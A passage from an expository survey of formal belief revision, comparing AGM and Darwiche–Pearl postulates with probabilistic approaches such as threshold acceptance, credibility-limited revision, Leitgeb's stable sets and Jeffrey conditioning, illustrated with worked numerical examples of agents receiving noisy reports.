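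DP2 is the most disputed of the four. Schwind and Konieczny, in *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision* (2020), repeat an objection that uses the circuit. An agent with no information learns in one message that the adder and the multiplier both work, then hears that the adder is broken. DP2 makes it forget that the multiplier works, because the new sentence contradicts the message as a whole. They also quote Lehmann, who thought the right response depends on why the agent retracts the message. The agent should discard the whole message if the source has proved unreliable, but if another report has merely contradicted part of it, the rest may well be true. An agent with noisy sources needs both responses, and DP2 permits only the more drastic one here.

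### The defence of success

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success the most controversial of the first six postulates, partly because an agent may find some statements so implausible that nothing could make it believe them. With noisy sources, success causes problems even for claims that are much less implausible. In the running example, an agent that revises by the claim after one report must believe it, although its probability is only 0.31.

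Gärdenfors's answer, as Friedman and Halpern describe it, is that the agent revises by A only when it has somehow come to accept A. The success postulate then holds almost by definition. The tool's report is evidence that might lead the agent to accept the claim, and the agent revises by the claim only if it does accept it.

This defence keeps the postulate but moves the problem of noise to an earlier step. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a very light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. One trial will probably not change her mind, though repeated trials might. In an earlier version of the paper, Friedman and Halpern (1996) add that such an agent would have to track how often it had observed something and under what circumstances.

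A belief set cannot store that record. The tool's first report does not change the agent's belief set. When a second report arrives, whether the agent accepts it depends partly on the first, which the belief set did not record. The step before revision therefore needs its own memory, along with a prior and an estimate of the tool's reliability, none of which AGM supplies. Schwind and Konieczny explicitly separate the two steps in the same way, assuming that an "exogenous" process has already decided which information is credible enough to use.

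A theory may reasonably leave its input to be determined by something else, as both Jeffrey's rule and AGM do. But Jeffrey's rule can take as input a shift in a claim's probability from 0.1 to 0.31, and we can then calculate the consequences for other claims. AGM can only take the claim itself or no input at all, so much more of the reasoning has to happen before AGM is applied.

The agent could instead revise by the sentence "the tool reported A", which it has good reason to accept. Success then requires it to believe only that the tool reported A, and what it concludes about A itself depends on how plausible it finds the worlds where the tool is wrong. Friedman and Halpern mention this treatment of unreliable sensors in a footnote.

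### Four reports against one

Suppose a designer ignores Gärdenfors's restriction and has the agent revise by the content of each report. The agent receives four reports of A, then one of "not A". Under the success postulate, it ends up believing "not A". If the report of "not A" had arrived first, the same five reports would have left the agent believing A.

If the reports are independent and come from the tool in the running example, they raise the odds of A from 1:9 to 64:9, whatever order they arrive in. A then has a probability of about 0.88, so the AGM agent ends up believing not-A, which has a probability of about 0.12.

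Success alone produces this reversal, and DP2 removes any effect the earlier reports might still have had. Because "not A" contradicts A, DP2 lets us drop the four earlier revisions one at a time, which leaves K * (not A). The agent believes exactly what it would have believed without the four reports, and the same would be true of any number of earlier reports of A.

Some writers want recent information to count for more. In connection with a problem that Hans Rott called temporal incoherence, *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) quotes the principle that recency "should translate systematically into comparative importance, strength or entrenchment". Schwind and Konieczny accept that it makes sense to prioritize the newest information in successive scientific theories or school lessons, where later material corrects what came before. But the fifth reading from a sensor is no better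 than the first four unless the sensor has improved or the world has changed.

When the world changes, an agent needs a different operation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls updating. Suppose an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If it learns that the table holds a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine, but it should not conclude this if it instead learns that someone has since put a book there. In the second case, the later message takes priority over the earlier one only because it describes a later time.

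### Letting the agent decline a report

Several theories drop success so that the agent can reject information. In David Makinson's screened revision (1997), some beliefs form a protected core. The agent tests whether A is consistent with the core beliefs it currently holds. If so, it revises by A while keeping all of them, for instance by choosing the most plausible A-worlds in which they are all true. If not, it rejects A and leaves its belief set unchanged.

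Credibility-limited revision, which Sven Ove Hansson and co-authors introduced in 2001, replaces the core with a set of credible sentences. The agent revises by A in the ordinary way if A is in the set, and otherwise changes nothing. In *Credibility-Limited Improvement Operators* (2014), Booth, Fermé and colleagues define a sentence as credible if it is true in at least one possible world that the agent regards as credible. These worlds include all those compatible with the agent's beliefs.

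Selective revision, introduced by Eduardo Fermé and Hansson, lets an agent accept part of a report A. A function f selects the part that the agent is willing to accept, normally a consequence of A, and the agent revises by f(A). If f(A) is a tautology, the agent has rejected the whole report.

The surviving postulates follow from these definitions, given that K is consistent, that the underlying revision satisfies all eight and that f(A) follows from A:

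| Postulate | Screened | Credibility-limited | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure, inclusion, consistency | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Success | Only if A passes the test | Only if A is credible | Only for f(A) |
| Vacuity | Survives | If all sentences compatible with K are credible | If f leaves such sentences whole |
| Extensionality | Survives | If equivalent sentences are equally credible | If f treats equivalent sentences alike |
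| Superexpansion | Survives | Depends on the credible set | Depends on f |
| Subexpansion | Can fail | Can fail | Depends on f |

Subexpansion can fail because the agent may reject an acceptable part of a message along with an unacceptable one. Suppose the agent's core includes the belief that the building has power, and a message arrives that the power is off and the printer is out of paper. Screened revision rejects the whole message, although the agent would have accepted the part about the printer if it had arrived alone. Selective revision can accept that part and reject the rest.

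For noisy reports, the vacuity postulate causes as much trouble as the success postulate. In the running example, the agent starts by suspending judgment on the claim. Neither the claim nor its negation conflicts with the belief set, so vacuity makes the agent accept whichever the tool reports first. Screened revision doesn't prevent this, and neither does the possible-worlds version of credibility-limited revision, in which every sentence compatible with the agent's beliefs is credible. These methods protect an agent against reports that contradict what it firmly believes. On an open question, it still accepts the first report, and if both answers are credible, it ends up believing whichever was reported last.

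To decline a report on an open question, the agent needs a credible set or a function f that violates vacuity. It also needs to know the report's source. All three methods test only a sentence's content, so they treat a precise instrument's reading and a rumor the same way when the content is the same.

Booth and colleagues also object that rejected reports have no cumulative effect in credibility-limited revision. For example, an amateur painter doubts that a new painting is any good, and one person after another praises it. If the painter finds the praise incredible and each compliment changes nothing, the tenth is no more likely to be accepted than the first. With their own operators, a rejected report still makes its claim somewhat more plausible, so an agent who hears it enough times comes to believe it.

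### When the order of reports carries no information

Schwind and Konieczny take on the recency objection directly. In their example, Yuko asks her friends about two products. Agathe recommends one and Betty the other, and then Charlie writes that neither is worth buying. If Yuko revises by each message she ends up agreeing with Charlie, for no better reason than that he answered last. They therefore require commutativity: if Ψ is the agent's epistemic state and ∘ is its rule for taking in a report, then

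Bel(Ψ ∘ A₁ ∘ … ∘ Aₙ)

must be the same for every ordering of the reports A₁ to Aₙ, where Bel picks out the agent's beliefs. The requirement is for reports that are all credible enough to use and have no known differences in credibility.

No consistent agent can satisfy both commutativity and success. If the agent receives A and then "not A", success requires it to believe "not A". If it receives them in the reverse order, success requires it to believe A. Commutativity makes the two belief sets equal, so the agent would have to believe both A and "not A".

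Schwind and Konieczny drop the success postulate and have the agent keep every report, merging the whole list again whenever a new one arrives. In the simplest version, each world gets one penalty point for every report that is false in it, and the agent believes what is true in all the worlds with the fewest points. After four reports of A and one of "not A", the A-worlds have one point and the others have four, so the agent believes A. This is the only one of their merging operators that satisfies a counterpart of DP2, but they do not consider the others' failure a serious drawback, given objections to DP2 such as the one about the circuit.

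A plausibility order is not enough for this. With a single claim A, there are two worlds and only three possible orders: A ahead, "not A" ahead, or a tie. An agent that has received one report of A and an agent that has received five both put A ahead. If each then receives a report of "not A", the first should suspend judgment and the second should still believe A, but their identical orders cannot produce different responses. The agent has to store how far ahead A is, as the point totals do.

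Counting points still gives the first report too much weight. An agent with an empty list believes A after one report of A, however improbable A was beforehand. The agent could enter its initial doubt as earlier reports of "not A", but often only approximately. For example, prior odds of 1 to 9 for A are equivalent to about 1.6 such reports from a tool with a likelihood ratio of 4, and the list can hold only whole reports.

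## Which AGM postulates fail when beliefs are read off updated probabilities

An agent that keeps probabilities can give its initial doubt exactly the right weight, which an agent that counts reports often cannot do. After each report, it updates its probabilities by Bayes' theorem and decides again which claims to accept. This procedure does not guarantee that its beliefs will change as the AGM theory requires. Delgrande checked the eight AGM postulates in 2012 and found that few hold. Some failures come from noise in the reports, and others come from the acceptance threshold and remain even when every report is certain.

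### Two ways to read beliefs off probabilities

The plain threshold rule, which accepts every claim whose probability is at least c, leads to the lottery paradox. In other cases, whether the accepted claims are closed under logic depends on how probability is spread over the worlds. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact test for closure when every world has positive probability. The accepted claims are closed if and only if each world where the least probable accepted claim is true is more probable than all the worlds where that claim is false combined.

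One of their examples has four worlds, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.9, the least probable claim the agent accepts is that the actual world is one of the first two. Its beliefs are closed under logical consequence because each of those two worlds is more probable than the last two combined (0.1). At a threshold of 0.7, its beliefs are not closed, because it accepts that the actual world is one of the first two (0.9) and that it is not the second (0.7), but does not accept that it is the first (0.6).

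The test is harder to pass when the agent's beliefs leave more possibilities open. If n worlds are compatible with everything the agent accepts, their total probability must exceed n/(n + 1) to pass, which is about 0.952 for twenty worlds. In a fair lottery with twenty tickets, the plain rule gives closed beliefs only if the threshold is above 0.95. The agent then accepts only that some ticket will win.

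Delgrande's rule, which collects worlds from the most probable downwards until their total reaches c, produces closed beliefs whatever the probabilities, but it can make the agent too cautious. Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, consider someone about to flip a fair coin 100 times. All the sequences of heads and tails are equally probable, so if each sequence is a separate world, the agent cannot even accept that there will be at most 90 heads. Goodman and Salow therefore group worlds into answers to a question, such as "How many heads will there be?", and apply essentially Delgrande's rule to the answers, so the agent's beliefs depend on the question.

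### The postulates after one report

The table shows which postulates hold under each rule. A report is called certain if the agent treats it as never wrong and therefore conditions on the claim itself. The last two columns assume that the claim had nonzero probability before the report.

| Postulate | Delgrande's rule, noisy report | Delgrande's rule, certain report | Plain threshold, certain report |
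|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closure | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| 2. Success | Can fail | Holds | Holds |
| 3. Inclusion | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |
| 4. Vacuity | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| 5. Consistency | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| 6. Extensionality | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 7. Superexpansion | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |
| 8. Subexpansion | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

The success postulate fails in the running example because one report raises the claim's probability only to 0.31, which is too low for the agent to accept it. Delgrande proves that the agent will accept the claim after enough repetitions of the report if the claim's initial probability was above zero. Once the agent accepts the claim, further reports of it never make the agent give up a belief.

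Delgrande's counterexample to inclusion has a threshold of 0.97 and a source of reliability 0.8:

| World | Before | After a report of A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.975 |
| A and not B | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| B and not A | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| The agent accepts | A | A and B |

Before the report, the most probable world has a probability just below the 0.97 threshold, so the agent has to include the second world too. It therefore accepts A and suspends judgment on B. A report of A then raises the first world's probability above 0.97, and the agent starts to believe B, which does not follow from A and its old beliefs. This happens even though the agent already believed A and the report slightly raised the probability of "A and not B".

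Delgrande's counterexample to vacuity has a threshold of 0.9. The agent believes A, has no opinion about B, and hears a report of B from a source of reliability 0.9. The other columns repeat the calculation for different reliabilities:

| World | Before | q = 0.51 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.46 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.802 | 0.885 |
| A and not B | 0.46 | 0.450 | 0.180 | 0.089 | 0 |
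| B and not A | 0.06 | 0.061 | 0.094 | 0.105 | 0.115 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| The agent accepts | A | A | A or B | B | B |

Vacuity requires the agent to accept "A and B" in every column after the first, but the agent never does. With a reliability of 0.9, it stops believing A and starts believing B. With a reliability of 0.8, it stops believing A without coming to believe B, so it believes less than before. The report of B is mild evidence against A, because A is less probable among the worlds where B is true than among those where B is false. Repeating the report does not help, because reports of B leave the two B-worlds in the ratio 46 to 6, so the probability of "A and B" can never rise above 0.885.

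Extensionality holds because Delgrande gives all reports the same reliability. If reliabilities can differ, two equivalent sentences may lead to different beliefs. Neither of the resulting belief sets has to contain the other, although Delgrande suggests that one must. In the table, a report of B with reliability 0.51 leaves the agent believing A, while one with reliability 0.9 leaves it believing B, and neither belief implies the other.

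Superexpansion (postulate 7) and subexpansion (postulate 8) fail along with inclusion (postulate 3) and vacuity (postulate 4). Revising by a tautology changes nothing, so postulates 7 and 8 reduce to 3 and 4 when the first of their two sentences is a tautology.

### Noise and the threshold

We can separate the two causes by making the reports certain and seeing which postulates still fail. The success postulate now holds, so noise caused its failure. Inclusion still fails. If the agent becomes certain of A in the first example, "A and B" has probability 0.96 / 0.98, or about 0.98, which is still above the threshold of 0.97. Vacuity also still fails, as the last column of the second table shows.

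Noise can also make vacuity fail, even without the interaction between A and B. In the running example, vacuity and success both require the agent to accept the claim after one report, but the agent still suspends judgment.

Goodman and Salow study only evidence learned with certainty, and they think some of these failures are correct. In one of their examples, someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and the agent's threshold for belief is 0.99. The agent initially believes that heads will come within seven flips, which has a probability of 127/128. Then the first flip lands tails. This was compatible with the agent's beliefs, so vacuity requires the agent to keep believing that heads will come by the seventh flip. But the chance of heads in the six remaining flips is only 63/64, or about 0.984, so the agent now believes only that heads will come by the eighth flip.

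Inclusion can fail in the same example. Suppose the agent walks away before the first flip and later learns that heads came within seven flips. It already believed this, but only as highly probable. Once it is certain, the probability that heads came within six flips rises to 126/127, or about 0.992, and the agent accepts that too.

Delgrande disagrees with Goodman and Salow about such cases. Delgrande finds it curious that an agent would stop taking a world seriously because of a report that agrees with that world. For Goodman and Salow, a belief that goes beyond the evidence is weaker than the evidence, so an agent that learns the belief is true has more evidence and can draw further conclusions. Their explanation fits the coin example, but it fits less well when a noisy report merely repeats what the agent already believes. In that case, a new belief can depend on whether a total moves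 from just under the threshold to just over it.

Delgrande offers a repair for readers who share his intuition. The agent also stores the set of worlds compatible with its beliefs. After a report of A, it applies the threshold as usual and then puts back any world from the old set in which A is true. In the inclusion example, "A and not B" returns to the set and the agent goes on believing only A. The repair always restores inclusion, but it does not always restore superexpansion, although Delgrande states that it does. For a counterexample, let "A and B" have probability 0.88, "B and not A" 0.10, and "A and not B" 0.02, with a threshold of 0.96 and a reliability of 0.8. After a report of A, the agent believes only B, and adding B to that gives nothing new. After a report of "A and B", it believes both A and B, but superexpansion forbids the extra belief in A.

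Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly avoid the inclusion problem in another way, by comparing each world with the most probable one. The agent rules out a world if it is less than, say, a fifth as probable as the most probable world. A report of A does not change the ratio between two A-worlds, so confirming A cannot make the agent rule out one of them by comparison with the other. Goodman and Salow object that the agent can then believe something very improbable. Suppose a deck of cards is ordinary with probability 0.9, and is otherwise a trick deck of 52 aces of spades. If the agent considers both which deck it has and which card it will draw, each of the 52 possibilities for the ordinary deck has a probability of about 0.017. This is less than a fifth of the trick deck's 0.1, so the agent believes it has the trick deck.

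### Certain and nearly certain reports

Delgrande also considers a perfect source, whose reports are certain. A report of A then reduces the probability of every world where A is false to zero, and no later report can raise it. If the source later reports "not A", the agent has no possible worlds left. Delgrande compares this to a theory by Shapiro and co-authors in which observations are always correct, so such a conflict cannot arise unless the world changes.

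If reports are only nearly certain, the agent can recover from an error. Delgrande chooses a reliability so high that after a report of A, even the least probable A-world is more probable than any world where A is false. The order among the A-worlds stays the same, and so does the order among the other worlds. This is lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak proposed in 1994, and it satisfies all eight AGM postulates.

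However, the postulates hold for an agent that believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds, though they can fail for one that continues to apply a threshold. In the vacuity example, a report of B with a reliability of 0.99 puts both B-worlds ahead of the others, and lexicographic revision makes the agent believe "A and B". The world where A and B are both true has a probability of only 0.88, so an agent using the threshold rule still believes just B.

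Even the success postulate requires a more reliable source than Delgrande's condition does. In the running example, one report from a tool with a reliability of 0.91 makes the claim more probable than its negation, but raises its probability to only 0.53. The tool would need a reliability of about 0.994 for one report to raise the probability to the acceptance threshold of 0.95.

### Several reports in a row

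For sequences of reports, Delgrande tests DP1 to DP4 and Jin and Thielscher's independence postulate. This requires an agent to believe A after revising by A and then B, if it would not believe "not A" after revising by B alone. Delgrande concludes that DP1, DP2, DP4 and independence can all fail. The printed theorem lists DP3 both as holding and as able to fail, but the proof shows that it holds.

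DP2 fails in the running example. After a single report of "false", the agent accepts that the claim is false, with a probability of 0.97. If the tool reports "true" first and then "false", the reports cancel out and the agent suspends judgment. DP2 requires the agent to hold the same beliefs in both cases.

DP1 implies that a second report of A makes no difference after a first. Delgrande's counterexample has a threshold of 0.9 and a source of reliability 0.7. The worlds "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A" and "neither" start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04. After one report of A, the first world has a probability of 0.896, which is below the threshold, and the agent believes only A. After a second report, its probability is 0.917, which is above the threshold, and the agent believes B too. Independence fails whenever the agent suspends judgment on a claim and one report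 is too weak to settle it.

Delgrande gives no counterexample to DP4, and there cannot be one. DP4 says that if the agent considers A possible after a report of B, it must also consider A possible after reports of A and then B. The order of the reports does not affect the final probabilities, so we can put the report of A last. If the agent considers A possible before that report, the most probable A-world is among the worlds its beliefs leave open. The report makes that world more probable and every world where A is false less probable, so the agent's beliefs still leave it open. The matching condition can fail for the plausibility order, which ranks all the worlds that the agent's beliefs leave open as equally plausible.

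Delgrande attributes these failures to those ties. If we compare worlds by probability instead, all the corresponding conditions hold. For example, a report of A never changes which of two A-worlds is more probable. But DP2 can fail even for an agent that believes whatever is true in its most probable worlds. If A starts at even odds, a report of "not A" makes the agent believe "not A". After a report of A followed by one of "not A", the odds are even again and the agent believes neither A nor "not A". This violates DP2 because the first report still affects the agent's beliefs after the second contradicts it.

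### The plain threshold and the golden ratio

In *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, Ted Shear and Branden Fitelson (2018) ask how far an agent departs from AGM if it uses the plain threshold and learns things with certainty. They conclude that such an agent always satisfies success, inclusion and extensionality. Inclusion holds because "if E then X" is at least as probable before the agent learns E as X is afterwards. An agent that comes to accept X therefore already accepted "if E then X", and X follows from that and E. In Delgrande's counterexample to inclusion, his rule did not accept "if A then B", which had a probability of 0.98, but the plain rule would have. Konstantin Genin extended the inclusion result to Jeffrey's rule, so it does not require the evidence to be certain.

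Closure and consistency can fail because of the lottery paradox. Shear and Fitelson are more interested in vacuity, which can fail even when the agent's beliefs are closed and consistent before and after the update. In their example, an agent with a belief threshold of 0.85 is about to draw an object at random from an urn containing four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. Apart from tautologies, it believes only that the object will not be the red square, a proposition with probability 0.9. When it learns that the object is red, that probability falls to 2/3 and the agent gives up the belief. Vacuity would require it to keep the belief and infer that the object is a circle, although that too has a probability of only 2/3.

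Such failures can occur only if the threshold is above 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. To see why, suppose an agent with threshold t has closed and consistent beliefs. Suppose also that it believes X but gives up X after learning E, which is compatible with its beliefs.

- It did not already believe E. If it had, it would also have believed "E and X", and X would have kept a probability of at least t. So P(E) < t.
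- It did not believe "if E then not X", since together with X this would have ruled out E. So P(E and X) > 1 − t.
- It gave up X, so P(E and X) / P(E) < t. Since P(E) < t, it follows that P(E and X) < t².

Therefore 1 − t < t², which is true only if t is greater than (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

Shear and Fitelson conclude that an agent with closed, consistent beliefs and a threshold of 0.618 or less satisfies all six basic postulates. The beliefs must also be closed and consistent after the update, which is not guaranteed. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.6 is 70% sure that the organizers have canceled a lottery with three tickets. Its beliefs are closed, but then it learns that the lottery went ahead. Each ticket now has a 2/3 chance of losing, so the agent believes that each will lose, which contradicts its belief that one will win.

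The number 0.618 also appears in a second result, which does not assume closure. If an agent believes both E and X and then learns E, the probability of X cannot fall below (2t − 1)/t. When t is above 0.618, this bound is too high for the agent to come to believe "not X". But if t is 0.6, E and X each have a probability of 0.6, and "E and X" has a probability of 0.2, then learning E lowers the probability of X to 1/3 and the agent comes to believe "not X".

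The first result is of little use to a cautious agent. An agent with a threshold of 0.618 accepts claims that have as much as a 38% chance of being false, and the result does not guarantee vacuity at the running example's threshold of 0.95.

Vacuity can also fail under a smaller update. Flaminio and colleagues use Jeffrey's rule to raise the probability of a new claim only as far as the threshold, and change nothing if it is already there. Their method satisfies success, inclusion and extensionality, but closure, vacuity and consistency can still fail. In their counterexample to vacuity, four worlds have probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/8, and the threshold is 7/8. The agent believes that the first world is not the actual one. When it revises by "the actual world is one of the first two", the probability of that belief falls from 7/8 to 17/24, or about 0.71, which is below the threshold.

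### What each side concludes

Delgrande leaves two interpretations open. His rule may be a much weaker kind of revision than AGM. Alternatively, if the rule is rational, the AGM postulates cannot be requirements of rationality, at least for an agent with uncertain information.

Shear and Fitelson trace the disagreement over vacuity to whether an agent should ever give up a belief because of evidence that does not refute it. They think an agent sometimes should, and they describe AGM agents as more willing to risk error than threshold agents. If the agent's beliefs are closed and consistent and a threshold update violates vacuity, an AGM agent ends up with all the threshold agent's beliefs and some more.

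They also connect the threshold to how bad errors are. If an agent gains r from a true belief and loses w from a false one, it does best on average by accepting claims with a probability of at least w / (r + w). A threshold of 0.95 is therefore right if a false belief is 19 times as bad as a true one is good. A threshold of 0.618 or less is right only if a false belief is at most about 1.6 times as bad as a true one is good.

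They would also give up closure and consistency as universal requirements. They quote Richard Foley, who argued that if we had to avoid every recognizable inconsistency, we could believe only what is nearly certain. Delgrande's rule avoids inconsistency without such a high threshold, but it leaves out some claims that reach the threshold.

Goodman and Salow keep closure and reject vacuity. In their version of the trick-deck example, an agent with a threshold of 0.85 considers only whether the deck is fair, and begins by believing that it is. The agent draws the ace of spades, which is possible with a fair deck. The probability of a trick deck rises from 0.1 to about 0.85, just over the threshold, so the agent now believes that the deck is a trick deck.

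In *Belief revision revised*, Pearson (2025) also rejects a principle that several weaker successors to AGM retain. Under this principle, if you would lose your justification for believing something whether you learned E or "not E", you are not justified in believing it now. Pearson presents a counterexample and defends a theory in which an agent may rule out a possibility if and only if it is sufficiently improbable.

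The AGM theory's defenders can reply that the postulates were meant for claims the agent fully accepts. Gärdenfors proved that they all hold if the agent accepts exactly the claims with probability 1, provided that what it learns had a nonzero probability beforehand. But an agent with unreliable sources almost never reaches probability 1. Hannes Leitgeb keeps the postulates with a threshold below 1 by allowing only beliefs whose probability stays high whatever compatible evidence arrives. Goodman and Salow reply that in the coin example, this restriction leaves the agent with no beliefs about the number of flips, unless it believes that there will be only one.

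## Choosing Jeffrey's new probability so that the AGM postulates hold

The agents in the previous section updated their probabilities first and then checked what they believed. One can also start from the beliefs that AGM requires after revision by A, and look for a new probability of A that produces them under Jeffrey's rule. Delgrande and colleagues did this in 2025, using Leitgeb's idea that an agent's beliefs should stay probable given any evidence compatible with them.

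### Stable sets of worlds

Leitgeb applies the idea to sets of worlds. At a threshold of one half, a set is stable if its probability stays above one half whatever the agent learns, as long as the evidence leaves at least one of its worlds possible. Its probability is lowest when the evidence leaves only its least probable world and all the worlds outside the set. The set is therefore stable if and only if that world, and hence every world in the set, is more probable than all the outside worlds together.

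For any two stable sets, one contains the other. Otherwise each would have a world that the other lacked, and each of those two worlds would have to be more probable than the other. So if there are finitely many worlds, there is a smallest stable set. Under the stability rule, as Mierzewski (2025) calls it in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, the agent believes exactly what is true in every world in that set. Its beliefs are consistent because the set contains at least one world. They are closed under logical consequence because anything that follows from sentences true throughout the set is also true throughout it. In a fair lottery, only the set of all the worlds is stable, so the agent suspends judgment about whether each ticket will win.

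The previous section's test for closed beliefs under the plain threshold rule is also a test for stability. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues prove in *Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change* that a threshold equal to the probability of a stable set gives closed beliefs, and that closed beliefs always come from a stable set. In the earlier example, where the worlds have probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, the first world alone is a stable set, and so are the first two together, so thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 both give closed beliefs.

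Delgrande and colleagues use a threshold of one half throughout, which is a low standard. The running example has two worlds, so the agent believes whichever is more probable. Before any report, it believes that the claim is false, because it gives that a probability of 0.9. Leitgeb also allows a higher threshold r, which requires each world in the set to be more than r / (1 − r) times as probable as all the outside worlds together. At a threshold of 0.95, the ratio would have to exceed 19, but it is 9, so the agent would suspend judgment.

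### Why conditioning does not give the AGM result

Stable sets provide the plausibility order that AGM revision needs. The smallest stable set forms the first level. The agent then sets those worlds aside, finds the smallest stable set among the rest, and continues until every world has a level. If the agent revises by A and picks the most plausible A-worlds, its revision satisfies all eight postulates.

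That procedure settles the agent's new beliefs but not its new probabilities. The obvious way to get those is to condition on A, but the two procedures can disagree:

| World | Is A true? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.40 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 3 | No | 0.25 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.10 |

The smallest stable set contains worlds 1, 2 and 3, each of which is more probable than world 4. The agent therefore suspends judgment on A, although A has a probability of 0.75. The most plausible A-worlds are 1 and 2, so AGM revision by A leaves exactly those two open. If the agent conditions on A instead, the probability of world 1 rises to 0.53, which is more than that of the other worlds combined. The agent then believes that world 1 is actual, which violates Inclusion because this belief does not follow from A and the agent's old beliefs.

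Using a different rule to derive beliefs from probabilities would not remove the problem. Mierzewski reports that Kelly and Lin proved that no rule meeting some minimal conditions makes AGM revision always agree with conditioning.

Leitgeb's later theory lets the agent base its beliefs on any stable set, not just the smallest. After conditioning on A, worlds 1 and 2 still form a stable set, so the agent may believe what AGM revision requires. But it must then lower its acceptance threshold from 0.90 (the probability of worlds 1, 2 and 3 before the update) to 0.87 (the probability of worlds 1 and 2 after it). If the threshold stayed at 0.90, the agent would stop ruling out world 4. Mierzewski sees no clear reason to think such a shift rational unless one already accepts the AGM postulates.

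### The bounds on the new probability

Delgrande and colleagues keep the smallest stable set and replace conditioning with Jeffrey's rule. The agent gives A a new probability s below 1. Let M be the set of most plausible A-worlds before the update. The aim is to choose s so that M becomes the smallest stable set.

First, M must be stable. Let w be its least probable world. Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probability of every A-world by s / P(A), so w ends up with s × P(w) / P(A), and the worlds outside M together have 1 − s × P(M) / P(A). The first quantity exceeds the second if and only if

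s > P(A) / (P(w) + P(M))

Second, no smaller set may be stable. By the same reasoning, every smaller non-empty set X inside M, with least probable world v, must satisfy

s ≤ P(A) / (P(v) + P(X))

In the example, M contains worlds 1 and 2. The lower bound is 0.75 / (0.25 + 0.65), or about 0.833. World 1 alone gives the upper bound, 0.75 / (0.40 + 0.40) = 0.9375. The next table gives the outcome for two values inside this range and two outside it:

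| World | Before | s = 0.82 | s = 0.85 | s = 0.92 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | 0.40 | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.491 | 0.507 |
| 2 (A) | 0.25 | 0.273 | 0.283 | 0.307 | 0.317 |
| 3 (not A) | 0.25 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.080 | 0.050 |
| 4 (A) | 0.10 | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Worlds left open | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 |

At 0.82, worlds 3 and 4 have a combined probability of 0.289, more than world 2. The agent cannot rule out world 3, so it still does not believe A, and success fails. At 0.95, world 1 has more than half the probability. The agent believes A but also rules out world 2, so inclusion fails, as it did under conditioning. Delgrande and colleagues recommend the smallest value that works, here just above 0.833, because revision should change as little as possible.

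### When no value works

Sometimes no value of s satisfies both bounds. Suppose A is true in two worlds with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and false in a third with 0.25. The only stable set contains all three worlds, so M consists of the two A-worlds. The lower bound requires s to be above 0.75, and the upper bound requires it to be at most 0.75. A already has a probability of 0.75, and any increase raises the first world's probability above one half. The agent therefore goes straight from suspending judgment on A to believing that the first world is actual.

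Flaminio and colleagues give a simple test for such cases. When the worlds in M are listed from most to least probable, a suitable s exists if and only if each world before the last is more probable than the last by less than the total probability of the worlds listed after it. In the three-world case, the first world is more probable than the last by 0.25, and the worlds after it also total 0.25, so no suitable s exists. In the four-world example, the corresponding figures are 0.15 and 0.25, so the first world meets the condition.

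Some value below 1 always satisfies the lower bound. The theorem of Delgrande and colleagues therefore has two parts:

- If s satisfies the lower bound, then closure, success, vacuity, consistency, extensionality and subexpansion hold.
- If s also satisfies the upper bound, then inclusion and superexpansion hold too.

They make an exception for contradictions, which the agent ignores even though AGM requires it to believe them. They also suggest that inclusion and superexpansion may be too strict for an agent with probabilities.

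The first part needs a qualification, because subexpansion relates revision by A to revision by "A and B". If s satisfies only the lower bound, the agent must use the same s for both. Suppose the agent in the four-world example revises by A with an s of 0.95 and so believes that it is in world 1. If it had instead revised by "world 1 or world 2" with an s of 0.75, it would have left both worlds open, although subexpansion requires it to believe that it is in world 1. No fixed value of s satisfies both bounds for every sentence, since s must lie between 0.722 and 0.8125 for "world 1 or world 2" but above 0.833 for A.

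The Darwiche–Pearl conditions on the plausibility order hold only in a weaker form. If one A-world was strictly more plausible than another, revising by A may make them tie but cannot reverse their order. The same is true for two worlds where A is false, and for an A-world that was strictly more plausible than a world where A is false. But tied worlds may separate, so DP1 can fail.

To show this, Delgrande and colleagues add four very improbable worlds to the example, with probabilities in the proportions 45, 25, 20 and 10. A is true in all of them except the second. The first three are tied before the agent revises by A. Revising with an s of 0.9 changes the proportions to 54, 10, 24 and 12, and the first world moves ahead of the rest. Suppose the agent next learns that the actual world is either the first or the third. The agent now believes that the first is the actual world, but without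 the earlier revision by A it would have considered both possible.

### The reliability of the report

Both bounds depend only on the agent's current probabilities, not on the source's reliability. In the running example, where the claim has a probability of 0.1, the lower bound is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5, and there is no upper bound. An agent that makes the smallest sufficient change would therefore raise the claim's probability to just over 0.5 after one report, whether the source's reliability was 0.6 or 0.99. Bayes' theorem gives 0.14 for the first source and 0.92 for the second.

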